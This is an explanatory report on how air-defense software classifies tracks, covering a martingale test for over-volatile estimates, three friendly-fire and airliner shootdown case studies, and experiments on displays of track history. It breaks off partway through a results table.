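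The theorem shows that a complete belief can replace the history, but not that one class and one score can. If the software calculated the joint probability of the object's class, its behavior, a swap and a sensor fault, the history would again be redundant. Taken to the extreme, this approach always works, because, as *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) notes, any process meets the theorem's condition if the "state" is its complete past. But the belief is then no longer a single number. "Drone, 0.96" leaves out the 82 percent chance of a swap, which the operator needs to know about to worry about the airliner.

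### Four meanings of a changed label

A change from "airliner" to "drone" can mean at least four things, and each requires treating the earlier evidence differently.

| Meaning | Example | Signs in the record | Older evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Glare distorts several frames | The label soon changes back, while speed and height stay the same | Keep it |
| Better evidence | The object comes close enough for the camera to resolve its shape | The label changes as the range falls, or when another sensor starts reporting | Keep it, at its lower weight |
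| Real change in the object or its behavior | A drone that was hovering flies off like a small airplane | Speed, height or transmissions change at the same time | Keep what concerns class, drop what concerns behavior |
| Different object | Two aircraft cross and the software swaps their tracks | Another track passed close by, or the position jumped | Move it to the other track |

None of these signs is conclusive. An aircraft may come into clear view just as another crosses its path, so it can be hard to tell whether the classification changed because the evidence improved or because the tracker swapped the two aircraft. A real change in behavior, such as a turn, can also cause noise.

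Waiting helps with noise, since the label will probably change back once the glare has gone, but it makes a swap harder to notice. Reports about the new object soon outweigh the old ones, and ten seconds later Track B might be labelled "drone, 0.99". That label is correct for the object the track now follows, so the current estimate shows no sign of the swap. But the track may still carry the "neutral" identity it got from the airliner's transponder, and the label's history is one of the few places where an operator could find a sign of the swap.

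### A test for estimates that move too much

Software can check some histories automatically because the current estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of the possible estimates after the next look. In the sensor example above, one more look would move the estimate to 0.94 with a probability of 0.68 or to 0.50 with a probability of 0.32, and the average of these is 0.80, the current estimate. If the software could predict that the next look would raise the estimate on average, it should have raised the estimate already. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

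Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, prove that repeated forecasts of one event are calibrated, given all the earlier forecasts, exactly when the forecasts and then the outcome form a martingale. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which is assessed for each score separately. A running average generally doesn't meet this condition. If an average has fallen from 0.90 to 0.82 to 0.75 because recent frames fit another class better, an operator would be right to expect from the trend that it will fall further.

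The test itself comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure an estimate's movement as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5 and zero when the class is certain. If *p* is the current estimate and *p′* the next one, the martingale property means that the average of *p′* is *p*. It follows that

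expected movement = E[(*p′* − *p*)²] = E[*p′*²] − *p*²,

expected fall in uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*) − E[*p′*(1 − *p′*)] = E[*p′*²] − *p*².

At each step, the amount an estimate should move, on average, equals the average drop in its uncertainty, so the totals over a whole track are also equal. In the sensor example, both come to 0.042.

Since uncertainty can't fall below zero, the expected movement over a track can't exceed the uncertainty at the start, which is 0.25 for a track that begins at 0.5. An estimate that swings ten times between 0.3 and 0.8 has a total movement of 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. At most one in ten calibrated tracks that begin at 0.5 can move that much or more, because a larger share would push the average above 0.25.

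This bound is very loose. For tracks that start at 0.5, Augenblick and Rabin prove that there is at most a 5 percent chance of movement above 2.065, and they believe the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. Counting the swings gives a far tighter limit. If a calibrated estimate that the object is a drone stands at 0.3, the chance that it ever reaches 0.8 is at most 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, because the object would have to be a drone in 80 percent of the cases that reach 0.8. *Beliefs Across Time* (Denain and Steinhardt) gives a bound for repeated crossings, which works out at about 1 in 18,000 for ten crossings between these levels. *Bounding changes in probability over time* (Davis, 2013) calculates the exact maximum probability for any given number and size of swings, without assuming that the observations are independent. *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (Leike and Hutter, 2014) restates Davis's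 result in a form that gives (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049, for ten alternating swings of at least 0.5.

The movement measure is still more useful for testing a whole system, because it works with changes of every size and testers can average it over many tracks without knowing what the objects really were. Augenblick and Rabin simulated how several mistakes affect an estimate that starts at 0.5, is updated with 20 reports that are each right 75 percent of the time, and is then set to the true answer. A correct estimate has a ratio of 1.

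| Mistake, in terms of the logarithm of the odds | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| New reports count 25% too much | 1.27 |
| New reports count 25% too little | 0.73 |
| The old estimate counts 25% too little | 2.44 |
| The old estimate counts 25% too much | 0.90 |

Multiplying the scores of near-identical frames as if they were independent resembles the first mistake, and using a rule that gives little weight to older frames resembles the third. In the extreme case, an estimate that uses only the latest frame can be well calibrated in the ordinary sense and still swing back and forth forever, which the test detects but an ordinary calibration check misses.

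The same researchers applied the test to real predictions. More than 3,000 people who forecast geopolitical events changed their estimates 20 percent too much. An algorithm that updated a baseball team's chance of winning during each game changed its estimates slightly too little. With enough data, the test can therefore find small faults in a machine's estimates as well as in people's.

Even small jitter can push a track over its allowance, because the squared changes add up quickly. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds 0.005 to the expected movement at each step. On 30-frame-a-second video, that comes to 1.5 in ten seconds, six times the allowance for a track that starts at 0.5. If the noise arises only when someone measures or rounds the estimate, testers should subtract it, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) does when it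 applies the test to AI agents. If the estimate itself jitters, the excess is a real fault. In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) propose a filter that corrects such volatility without changing the model behind the forecasts, and apply it to predictions of basketball results.

### What the test can't show about one track

A large total on one track is evidence that something is wrong, but not proof. If a system checks 1,000 tracks a day against a 5 percent cutoff, up to 50 could exceed it by chance even with perfect estimates. The total also doesn't identify the cause. Glare, repeated evidence and two aircraft flying close together can all make an estimate swing, and the operator should respond differently to each.

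A small total movement is even less informative. Augenblick and Rabin show that a correct estimate can reach near certainty in many tiny steps, so testers can't reject a single track because its estimate moved too little. Like the flip rate, the test misses a steady error. If a camera mislabels a drone as a bird in every frame, the estimate falls smoothly from 0.5 toward zero and passes the test.

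Track B also passes. If "drone" started at 0.50, fell steadily to 0.01 and then rose to 0.80, the movement is at most 0.49² + 0.79² ≈ 0.86, well below even the 1.31 cutoff. The bound on a single rise is more informative. Of the calibrated estimates that fall to 0.01, at most one in 80 ever reaches 0.80 afterward. That is rare enough to justify checking whether another aircraft was nearby, but in busy airspace it will sometimes happen to a track with no fault.

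The test is more reliable over many tracks, but it can still miss errors. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their standard version only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about a dozen tracks that start at 0.5 and end with a known class. Opposite errors can also cancel out. In betting-market prices for sports events, they found too much movement early on and too little later, which nearly balanced over the whole event. A system that ignores one of its sensors, such as a signals receiver, can also pass with a ratio of exactly 1, because its estimate may be a good one given the remaining evidence.

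## Identification history in three air-defense misidentifications

American crews misidentified and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British jet in 2003 and a US Navy jet in 2024. Of the three cases, the 1988 one best supports the idea that a crew would hold fire if it could see how an identification came about. In that case, a label based on one stray radio reply stayed on the screen for four minutes. In 2003 the main problem was an overly broad classification rule, and in 2024 it was partly an equipment fault that the operators on duty didn't know about. The friendly-fire losses of 2026 can't be used as evidence for or against the idea unless investigators publish a cause.

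### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the Airbus and killed all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's findings from the official inquiry he led. His team could compare the crew's memories with the ship's recordings of radar data, IFF replies and many of the operators' button presses.

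The table shows how the identification developed. Times are in Greenwich time, and distances are in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy", following a standing rule for aircraft leaving Iran |
| 06:48 | 44 | Software changes the track number from 4474 to 4131 |
| 06:50 | 34 | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14, and another operator adds an "F-14" tag on the large screens |
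| 06:51 | 28 | The ship reports an approaching Iranian F-14 to its commander, and an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:54:05 | 12 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | The first missile hits the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge the officer who suggested the track was a commercial aircraft, but it remained labeled an F-14. The identification supervisor had checked the airline timetable when the track appeared, but this didn't help because the flight was 27 minutes late.

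The new label spread unevenly among the crew, as their radio warnings show. On the military distress frequency, the operator addressed the aircraft as an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" at 06:49, an "Iranian fighter" at 06:51 and an "Iranian F-14" at 06:52. A second operator on the same ship, using the civil distress frequency, was still addressing it as an "unknown aircraft" at 06:52.

### The radio reply behind the F-14 label

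IFF equipment uses several types of challenge, called modes. Civil and military aircraft both answer Mode III, but only military aircraft answer Mode II. According to the ship's recordings, Flight 655 answered only Mode III, with the code 6760. But the identification supervisor reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, a code linked to Iranian F-14s in the ship's intelligence.

Fogarty's team traced the probable mistake to a setting on the supervisor's console. When an operator selected a track and challenged it, the equipment accepted replies only from a small area, called the range gate, which did not follow the track. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so its symbol moved toward the ship while the gate stayed near the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and the console probably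 received a genuine reply from another aircraft, possibly a military one on the ground.

The large screens showed the tag "F-14" with no source or time. Several operators believed that the ship's signals intelligence team had independently reported an F-14. The team denied this, although Fogarty thought the team had probably raised the first alert. An operator could therefore have counted two confirmations when there was one IFF reply and one report that nobody could trace.

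A provenance record beside the tag could have shown that the tag was based on a Mode II reply about four minutes old, that the ship's automatic IFF system had never registered such a reply from this track, and that another operator had repeated the challenge and received only Mode III. The record would have shown how weak the evidence for an F-14 was, though it would not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner.

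Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the findings as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not think this would have changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. The objection is serious because the original identity came from a standing rule and did not depend on the stray reply. General George Crist, another reviewer, thought the label mattered more. He wrote that it convinced key members of the air-defense team that they were tracking an F-14, even though the Mode II reply never appeared again.

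The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. One of its operators saw a Mode III reply and judged that the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. The captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was not a threat. His decision is only weak evidence that the Vincennes would have held fire without the F-14 label, because the aircraft was not flying toward the Sides and he did not rely only on recognizing an airliner. He also considered what an F-14 could do to a ship.

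### The reported descent

The aircraft climbed continuously from takeoff until the missiles hit, but shortly before firing, Rogers heard reports that it was descending and speeding up toward his ship. The table compares the recorded altitudes with those that crew members later remembered.

| Distance in nautical miles | Recorded altitude in feet | Remembered altitude in feet |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 7,000 | 8,000 to 9,000 |
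| 20 | 10,000 | 9,000 to 10,500 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700, 7,800 and 11,000 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 and 10,000 |
| Impact | 13,500 | 7,000 to 7,800 |

The large screens could not show altitude. An operator had to select the track and read the altitude as a number on a small console display, then compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats and relied on what his officers told him about the aircraft.

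Fogarty concluded that stress may have played a major role. He thought the tactical information coordinator, the operator who kept announcing the descent, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment". *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) points out a problem with this explanation: in a book about the incident, Rogers quoted the Navy's own medical team as finding it "highly implausible" that five or more people would share the same misperception. The stress explanation nevertheless became influential, and Congress funded a research program on tactical decisions under stress.

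Fogarty's team also suggested a simpler mistake: the coordinator confused altitude with range, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, and Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile. Both details match what someone would conclude from hearing the ranges "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet. Stress may have made this mistake more likely, but the coordinator could have made it without imagining an attack.

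Some of the low altitudes that witnesses remembered may also be readings from after the missiles hit. The ship's radar kept tracking the wreckage as it fell through 8,300 feet at 06:55:14 and 6,500 feet ten seconds later. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet came from this descent. The ship's message later that day also gave 7,800 feet, and the investigators did not begin their interviews aboard until July 6, so several witnesses could have been repeating one mistaken figure.

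### Track number 4474

Dotterway (1992), in the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, offers a different explanation, that the crew read the altitude of another aircraft. This explanation starts with the change of track number at 06:48.

The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, and the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. Software on the Vincennes correctly recognized that both numbers referred to one aircraft. It automatically kept 4131 and dropped 4474 without alerting the operators. Meanwhile, a destroyer in the Gulf of Oman happened to give the number 4474 to an A-6, a US Navy attack jet. At 06:51 a British ship, HMS Manchester, sent that track to the Vincennes over the data link.

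Rogers told Dotterway that he had asked, "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. By his account, an operator typed the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, so the console displayed data for the A-6. The operator then reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

The ship's recordings partly support this account. At 06:52 an operator at a fire-control console called up track 4474, the A-6, for five seconds. It was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the approaching aircraft's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit. Some also remembered the aircraft descending when the airliner was between 20 and 25 miles away, at about the time the operator looked up the A-6.

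Dotterway plotted 18 altitudes that crew members remembered. They showed only a weak downward trend, with a correlation of −0.49 between altitude and time. She then removed those close to the airliner's true altitude and two others that seemed out of place. The nine that remained had a correlation of −0.84, which she took as evidence of a second, descending aircraft. This stronger correlation is less convincing than it looks, because she had removed the memories that best fitted a climbing airliner. The remaining nine memories could equally have come from people who misheard the coordinator or remembered the falling wreckage.

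The timing is another difficulty. The A-6's track disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator looked it up, no later than about 06:53:45. Fogarty found that the altitudes passed to the captain were correct until about then, so most of the coordinator's reports of a descent came after the track had disappeared. The coordinator also remembered that the airliner's number had changed to 4131, so he is less likely to have looked up the old one. An operator who called up the A-6 should also have noticed that it was 110 miles away.

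But Fogarty's report does not rule out the mix-up. Its only reason for denying a "track crossover" is that no two aircraft shared the number 4131, and it does not discuss whether someone looked up 4474 by mistake. The recordings can't confirm Rogers's question or the answer, because they don't include the captain's button presses and the ship did not record its internal voice circuits. Roberts concluded that the dispute between the stress and track-number explanations might never be settled. *The Vicennes incident*, a later Naval Postgraduate School paper, also treats the swap as only one possible explanation.

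The track number was reused, and this may well have given Rogers one wrong answer, but it is a poor explanation for all the later reports of a descent. Designers can still easily remove the hazard. Software can keep a track's former numbers beside its current one, warn anyone who enters a recently dropped number, and delay reusing that number for another aircraft.

### Would the history have stopped the captain?

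A display of the track's history could have shown that the F-14 label depended on one old reply, that the aircraft had climbed continuously, and that its track number had changed. The altitude trend was probably the most useful of the three, but it describes the aircraft's movement rather than its classification.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had also left a shared military airfield, was flying toward Rogers and did not answer his warnings. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system.

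A better display alone may not prevent such an error. The officer who advised Rogers on air defense had the correct altitude on the console in front of him. According to Crist, a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but the officer trusted the spoken reports. A history panel on the same console would not have helped unless he looked at it. Crowe recommended putting "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, which would have made the information much harder to miss.

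Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books and equipment fell from the desks. He could have used a short warning such as "F-14: one reply, not repeated", but he is much less likely to have been able to study a list of every change.

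### The Patriot battery and the British Tornado

On the night of March 22, 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry.

The Tornado had just started descending toward its base when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The crew's screen showed a symbol for such a missile, which appeared to be coming straight at them. They challenged the object with IFF and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defense.

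The software had applied its rules as written. It classified missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a descending Tornado could meet them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Suppose that among tracks that approach a battery without answering IFF, one in 500 is an anti-radiation missile and the rest are aircraft. If the criteria for labeling a track a missile fit every missile and 1 percent of the aircraft, about five aircraft will be labeled missiles for every real missile, and only 17 percent of the "missile" labels will be right. If narrower criteria fit every missile but only 0.1 percent of the aircraft, 67 percent of the labels will be right.

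The missing IFF reply could also count twice. The software had already used it to classify the track as a missile. When the crew challenged the track and got no reply, they could easily take this as confirmation, although the same fault in the aircraft caused both failures to reply. A display that listed the reasons for the class, such as "flight path fits, no IFF reply", would have shown that the classification already relied on the missing reply.

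The Tornado's IFF had passed a check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted military mode, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a complete power failure on the Tornado would presumably have disabled both modes.

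The battery's main communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a better picture of the surrounding traffic would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

US and British officials emphasized different causes of the Tornado shootdown. US Central Command agreed that the Tornado's IFF failure was at fault, according to a news report copied in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published*, a discussion on a pilots' forum. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The board listed the Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training among the contributory factors, along with the Tornado's IFF and route planning. UPI's *UK Faults Self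 And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) adds that Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18 on April 2, 2003, killing its pilot. This second loss makes it harder to attribute the first to the Tornado's IFF failure alone.

The board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. This is the best evidence that time mattered, but a record of past classes can't show a change that has not happened yet. Patriot training also discouraged waiting by teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army, three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification as a missile and its destruction. The British figure is one minute, perhaps because The Cove's figure covers more than the time the crew had to decide.

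The Tornado's earlier movements might have helped the crew more than its earlier classes, if the battery had tracked it for long enough. It met the missile criteria only when it began to descend, so a longer track would have included flight that looked like an aircraft's. The British summary does not give the time of first detection or any earlier class, so the case is weak evidence that a hidden classification history caused the error. It is better evidence for displaying the reasons behind a class and testing how often those reasons also fit friendly aircraft.

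### The Gettysburg and the returning Super Hornets

On December 22, 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, shooting down one and narrowly missing the other. Nobody was seriously hurt. Business Insider, which reviewed the Navy's investigation before its release in December 2025, reported that the crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis in Yemen. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

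US forces had just attacked targets in Yemen, the Houthis had responded, and the jets defending the carrier had orders to return. At about that time, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the watch changed in the Gettysburg's combat information center, and a helicopter landing reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar. The ship's IFF system malfunctioned, as did the radar on an E-2D, the aircraft that monitors the sky around a carrier. Investigators also found that members of the watch did not understand the plan for the departure and return of the carrier's aircraft.

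The new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, though investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly.

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* gives more detail about the equipment. Operators told investigators about several kinds of IFF failure:

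- Stale replies stayed on the screen, so an operator could mistake an old position for a current one.
- Replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted military mode, were missing from the display, so a friendly aircraft could answer correctly and still look silent.
- IFF replies did not correlate with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships and aircraft share radar data, so a friendly reply could fail to reach the right track.

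The Link 16 data link had also dropped out repeatedly in the hours and days before the shootdown. That made it harder to get the missing identities from other ships and aircraft.

The Tornado probably failed to reply to IFF interrogation, whereas the problem on the Gettysburg was at least partly in the ship's own equipment. A missing reply there was therefore much weaker evidence that an aircraft was not friendly. The operators needed a warning on the display that IFF was unreliable. A spoken or written handover can also pass on that information, but only if one tired person remembers to mention it and another remembers it later.

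A history of the jets' identities might also have helped. If the ship had earlier tracked them as friends, a record such as "friend until the IFF failure, unknown since" would have given the new watch almost all the information they needed. But with less radar coverage and frequent data-link losses, the software might have lost track of the jets and started new tracks without that record.

Comparing several tracks could solve part of this problem. If one friendly aircraft is reclassified as unknown, its transponder may be broken, but if several are reclassified within a minute, the ship's own equipment is a much more likely cause. For example, if one friendly transponder in 100 fails during a flight, the chance that three particular ones all fail independently is one in a million. Software could detect this pattern and warn the operators, so they wouldn't have to read the history of every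 track.

In its official explanation, the Navy puts more emphasis on people. Janes quotes the Navy's three stated causes: too little integrated training between the Gettysburg and the carrier strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means crew members speak up firmly when they think a colleague is making a mistake.

The events after the launch support the Navy's view. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and that word of a possible friendly-fire incident then began to spread. The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. By then people had begun to hear the right explanation, so the problem was their slow response rather than a hidden identification.

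The equipment and training explanations are compatible. A well-trained crew that knew when the jets were due back might have recognized them despite the IFF fault, and a crew that knew about the fault might have been slower to treat unknown tracks as missiles. The investigators' remark about "multiple data points" suggests the ship had enough information to avoid the mistake, so missing history can't be the whole cause. The case is good evidence for displaying the health of the IFF system, especially after a change of watch. It is only indirect evidence for displaying past identities, which would have helped only if the ship had previously identified the jets as friendly and kept their tracks.

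## Displays of identification history and the experiments that tested them

Displays of a track's history have helped people in some experiments and hindered them in others. A log of recent changes made people much faster at spotting changes when they had nothing else to do. When they also had to assess aircraft and fire missiles, they found the work harder with the log and let more attackers through. A US Navy display with several forms of history helped experienced officers in a busy simulation, but it also contained other aids, so the test can't show how much the history contributed. Most of these experiments involved changes in an aircraft's motion, and few involved changes of class or identity.

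### Change blindness on military displays

When a symbol changes on a screen, it flickers briefly, which usually attracts the eye. An operator who is looking elsewhere misses the flicker and can then find the change only by comparing the screen with their memory of it. People are bad at this even when the change is large, a failure psychologists call change blindness.

DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, demonstrated change blindness with tasks like those of naval operators. Their display had only eight objects of interest, yet on nearly a third of the trials, participants needed at least two attempts to pick out the one that had changed. On 15 percent of the trials, they picked three wrong objects and after that did no better than random guessing.

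Moving aircraft make the comparison harder. In *Getting Back Up to Speed*, St. John and Smallman (2006) point out that an operator who has looked away must first work out which symbol on the screen corresponds to which remembered one. Tracking software solves the same association problem, but the operator has to do it from memory, often among dozens of similar symbols. Track numbers help only if the operator remembers them.

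Some changes are much easier to see than others. In *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, Durlach and Chen (2003) tested changes of class and identity separately. They asked 18 students to watch a US Army map display and report every change. The map showed one fixed symbol for the student's own unit and at most one other symbol.

A change of identity, such as friend to enemy, altered the symbol's color and usually its outline, and the students nearly always noticed it. A change of class altered only the small drawing inside the outline, and the students missed about a quarter of these changes. They missed them most often when the two drawings were similar. They noticed 53 percent of changes between an armored infantry vehicle and a wheeled vehicle, but more than 85 percent of changes to or from the simpler drawing for a reconnaissance unit.

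The same applies to naval symbols. If software reclassifies a yellow "unknown" track from airliner to drone, only the small icon changes, so the operator has to notice the kind of change the students missed most often.

Detection fell to about half when Durlach and Chen made changes while a student was doing another task on the same computer, or just as the student finished it. That average includes color changes, so a change of identity may also be easy to miss then. The students knew changes were coming and had little else on the map to look at, which suggests a busy operator would miss more, though trained operators may be better at telling the icons apart.

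Some symbol colors are also easier to notice than others. *Effect of Icon Affiliation and Distance Moved on Detection of Icon Position* (2010) reports that people were less likely to notice green symbols moving than blue or yellow ones, possibly because of how green looked against the map. Green is the standard color for neutral tracks. People also missed more moves of 0.9 mm than of 8.75 mm, but they rarely missed all ten moves in a series of small ones. Repeated motion gave them several chances to notice, which a single change of class does not.

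### The Navy's TADMUS display

After the Vincennes shootdown, Congress funded a Navy research program on stress called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). One of its products was an experimental display for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who advises the captain and directs the team. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe the display in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*.

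The designers began by watching experienced officers use existing equipment in simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast. The officers made several kinds of memory error:

- They forgot track numbers or confused them, for example remembering 7003 as 7033.
- They remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, or an approaching one as moving away.
- They attributed an earlier event to the wrong track, or thought they had already taken an action against one track when they had taken it against another.

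The officers also sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat for the whole scenario, even when new information arrived. The ship's system already held most of the facts they were missing, but the screens showed only the current numbers, so the officers had to remember the earlier ones.

The new display used the same data and showed track history in several forms. Its track profile plotted a track's altitude against distance from the ship and replayed the plot whenever an officer selected the track. An arrow beside the altitude showed whether it was rising, steady or falling.

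Each high-priority track also had a button showing its main data. Part of the button turned blue-green if the track had set off an alert since the officer last looked at it. Holding the button down opened a list of the track's past alerts. The list gave each alert's age instead of its clock time, because officers wanted the age and would otherwise have had to calculate it from the time.

The module closest to a classification history was a list called "basis for assessment". It listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track as a threat or non-threat, any missing information, and any assumptions the assessment required. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for instance, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon, and could send a friendly aircraft to check. The designers hoped that listing contrary evidence would stop officers from clinging to a first impression.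 The list explained the current assessment but did not record earlier ones, so an officer could not use it to find out that a threat had been classed as harmless a minute before.

### What officers wanted from a history

Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, showed 16 naval officers draft versions of the display with two ways to see past alerts. One listed every alert in chronological order. The other showed only the latest alert for each track, with a button that opened that track's earlier alerts.

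Twelve of the 16 preferred the version with one line per track, mainly because of space. The window had room for six lines, so in the full list a single busy track could push out the alerts for all the others. Officers said that existing systems already produced up to ten alerts a minute, and at that rate a six-line list covers the last 36 seconds.

Putting the history behind a button also has a drawback, because several of the officers strongly disliked having to click on anything. In the draft version, an officer who canceled a track's latest alert also lost access to the track's history until a new alert arrived. One officer suggested restoring the canceled line whenever someone selected the track again.

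Some captains doubted they would use such displays. One argued that he couldn't stop to read the screen when time was short and wouldn't need it otherwise. Others worried that studying one track would distract them from the overall picture. These are opinions about drafts, not measurements, but the objection about time turned out to be important in later experiments.

The officers found a graph of past altitude more useful than one of past speed. Several wanted altitude plotted against distance instead of time, because they thought in distances and could then compare the graph with the map. The version that Morrison and colleagues describe plots altitude against distance.

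### The test with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight expert teams, each centered on a captain and a tactical action officer. Each team worked through four simulated scenarios, two with its usual equipment and two with the display added. The scenarios presented many tracks in a short time, and a significant number of them were ambiguous.

At set moments, the researchers asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the display, the officers identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. Late in the scenario there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. Teams were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against an imminent threat when they had the display.

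They did not warn more tracks or illuminate more of them with radar. Several of the experts thought this might be a good sign, because both actions can provoke the other side, and an officer with a clear picture may reasonably hold back. The result is also consistent with the display having no effect on those decisions.

The teams' conversations provide better evidence about why the display helped. About a fifth of messages were attempts to clear up confusion. With the display, a smaller share of these concerned a track's speed, altitude, emissions or identity, which the display showed. Questions about where a track was, or how it had responded to a warning, were as common as before, and the display gave little help with either. If the teams had improved only because they were trying harder with a new tool, the drop in questions would probably have been less confined to information the display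 showed.

But the researchers did not test the modules separately. The display also ranked tracks by priority and listed the actions due against each one, and either feature could account for much of the improvement. They also tested an earlier version of the display than the one they describe. It wasn't linked to the map, and it included a module for comparing a track with typical aircraft, which officers disliked and the designers later removed.

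Officers rated the evidence list highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. The performance measures don't show whether the list would help officers avoid such attacks, because they cover critical tracks, warnings and defense against real threats. A display that made officers quicker to fire at everything would also have improved their defense against real threats.

### CHEX, a log of changes

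Mark St. John and Harvey Smallman studied one form of history display by itself. Their tool, Change History Explicit (CHEX), is a table beside the map. Whenever an aircraft does something significant, such as turning toward the ship, the software adds a row with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description of the event. Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map and every other row about it, so the user can see one aircraft's history without searching for its symbol.

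In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John review their first experiment, in which undergraduates watched a simulated airspace with 13 or 40 aircraft, left it for a minute of mental arithmetic, and then had to find the most threatening changes. With only the current map, they correctly identified 34 percent of the critical changes. Their confidence in their ability to do the task fell by 26 percent after they tried it.

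With 40 aircraft on the screen, people identified changes 80 percent faster with CHEX than with the plain map, and 40 percent faster than with a version that had an unlinked table and red circles around the changed aircraft. The circles all looked alike, so they added clutter without showing what had changed.

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes compared CHEX with replaying what happened, which many people find a more natural idea. They randomly assigned 35 people to one of five versions of the same task. Each person watched about 50 aircraft during three 15-minute scenarios and reported significant changes, of which there were about 36 per scenario. Five times in each scenario, the screen went blank for 30 or 120 seconds while the aircraft kept moving.

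| Version | What it added to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | People reported about 60% of changes |
| Replay | A button that replayed events since the last interruption at 20 times normal speed | Also about 60% |
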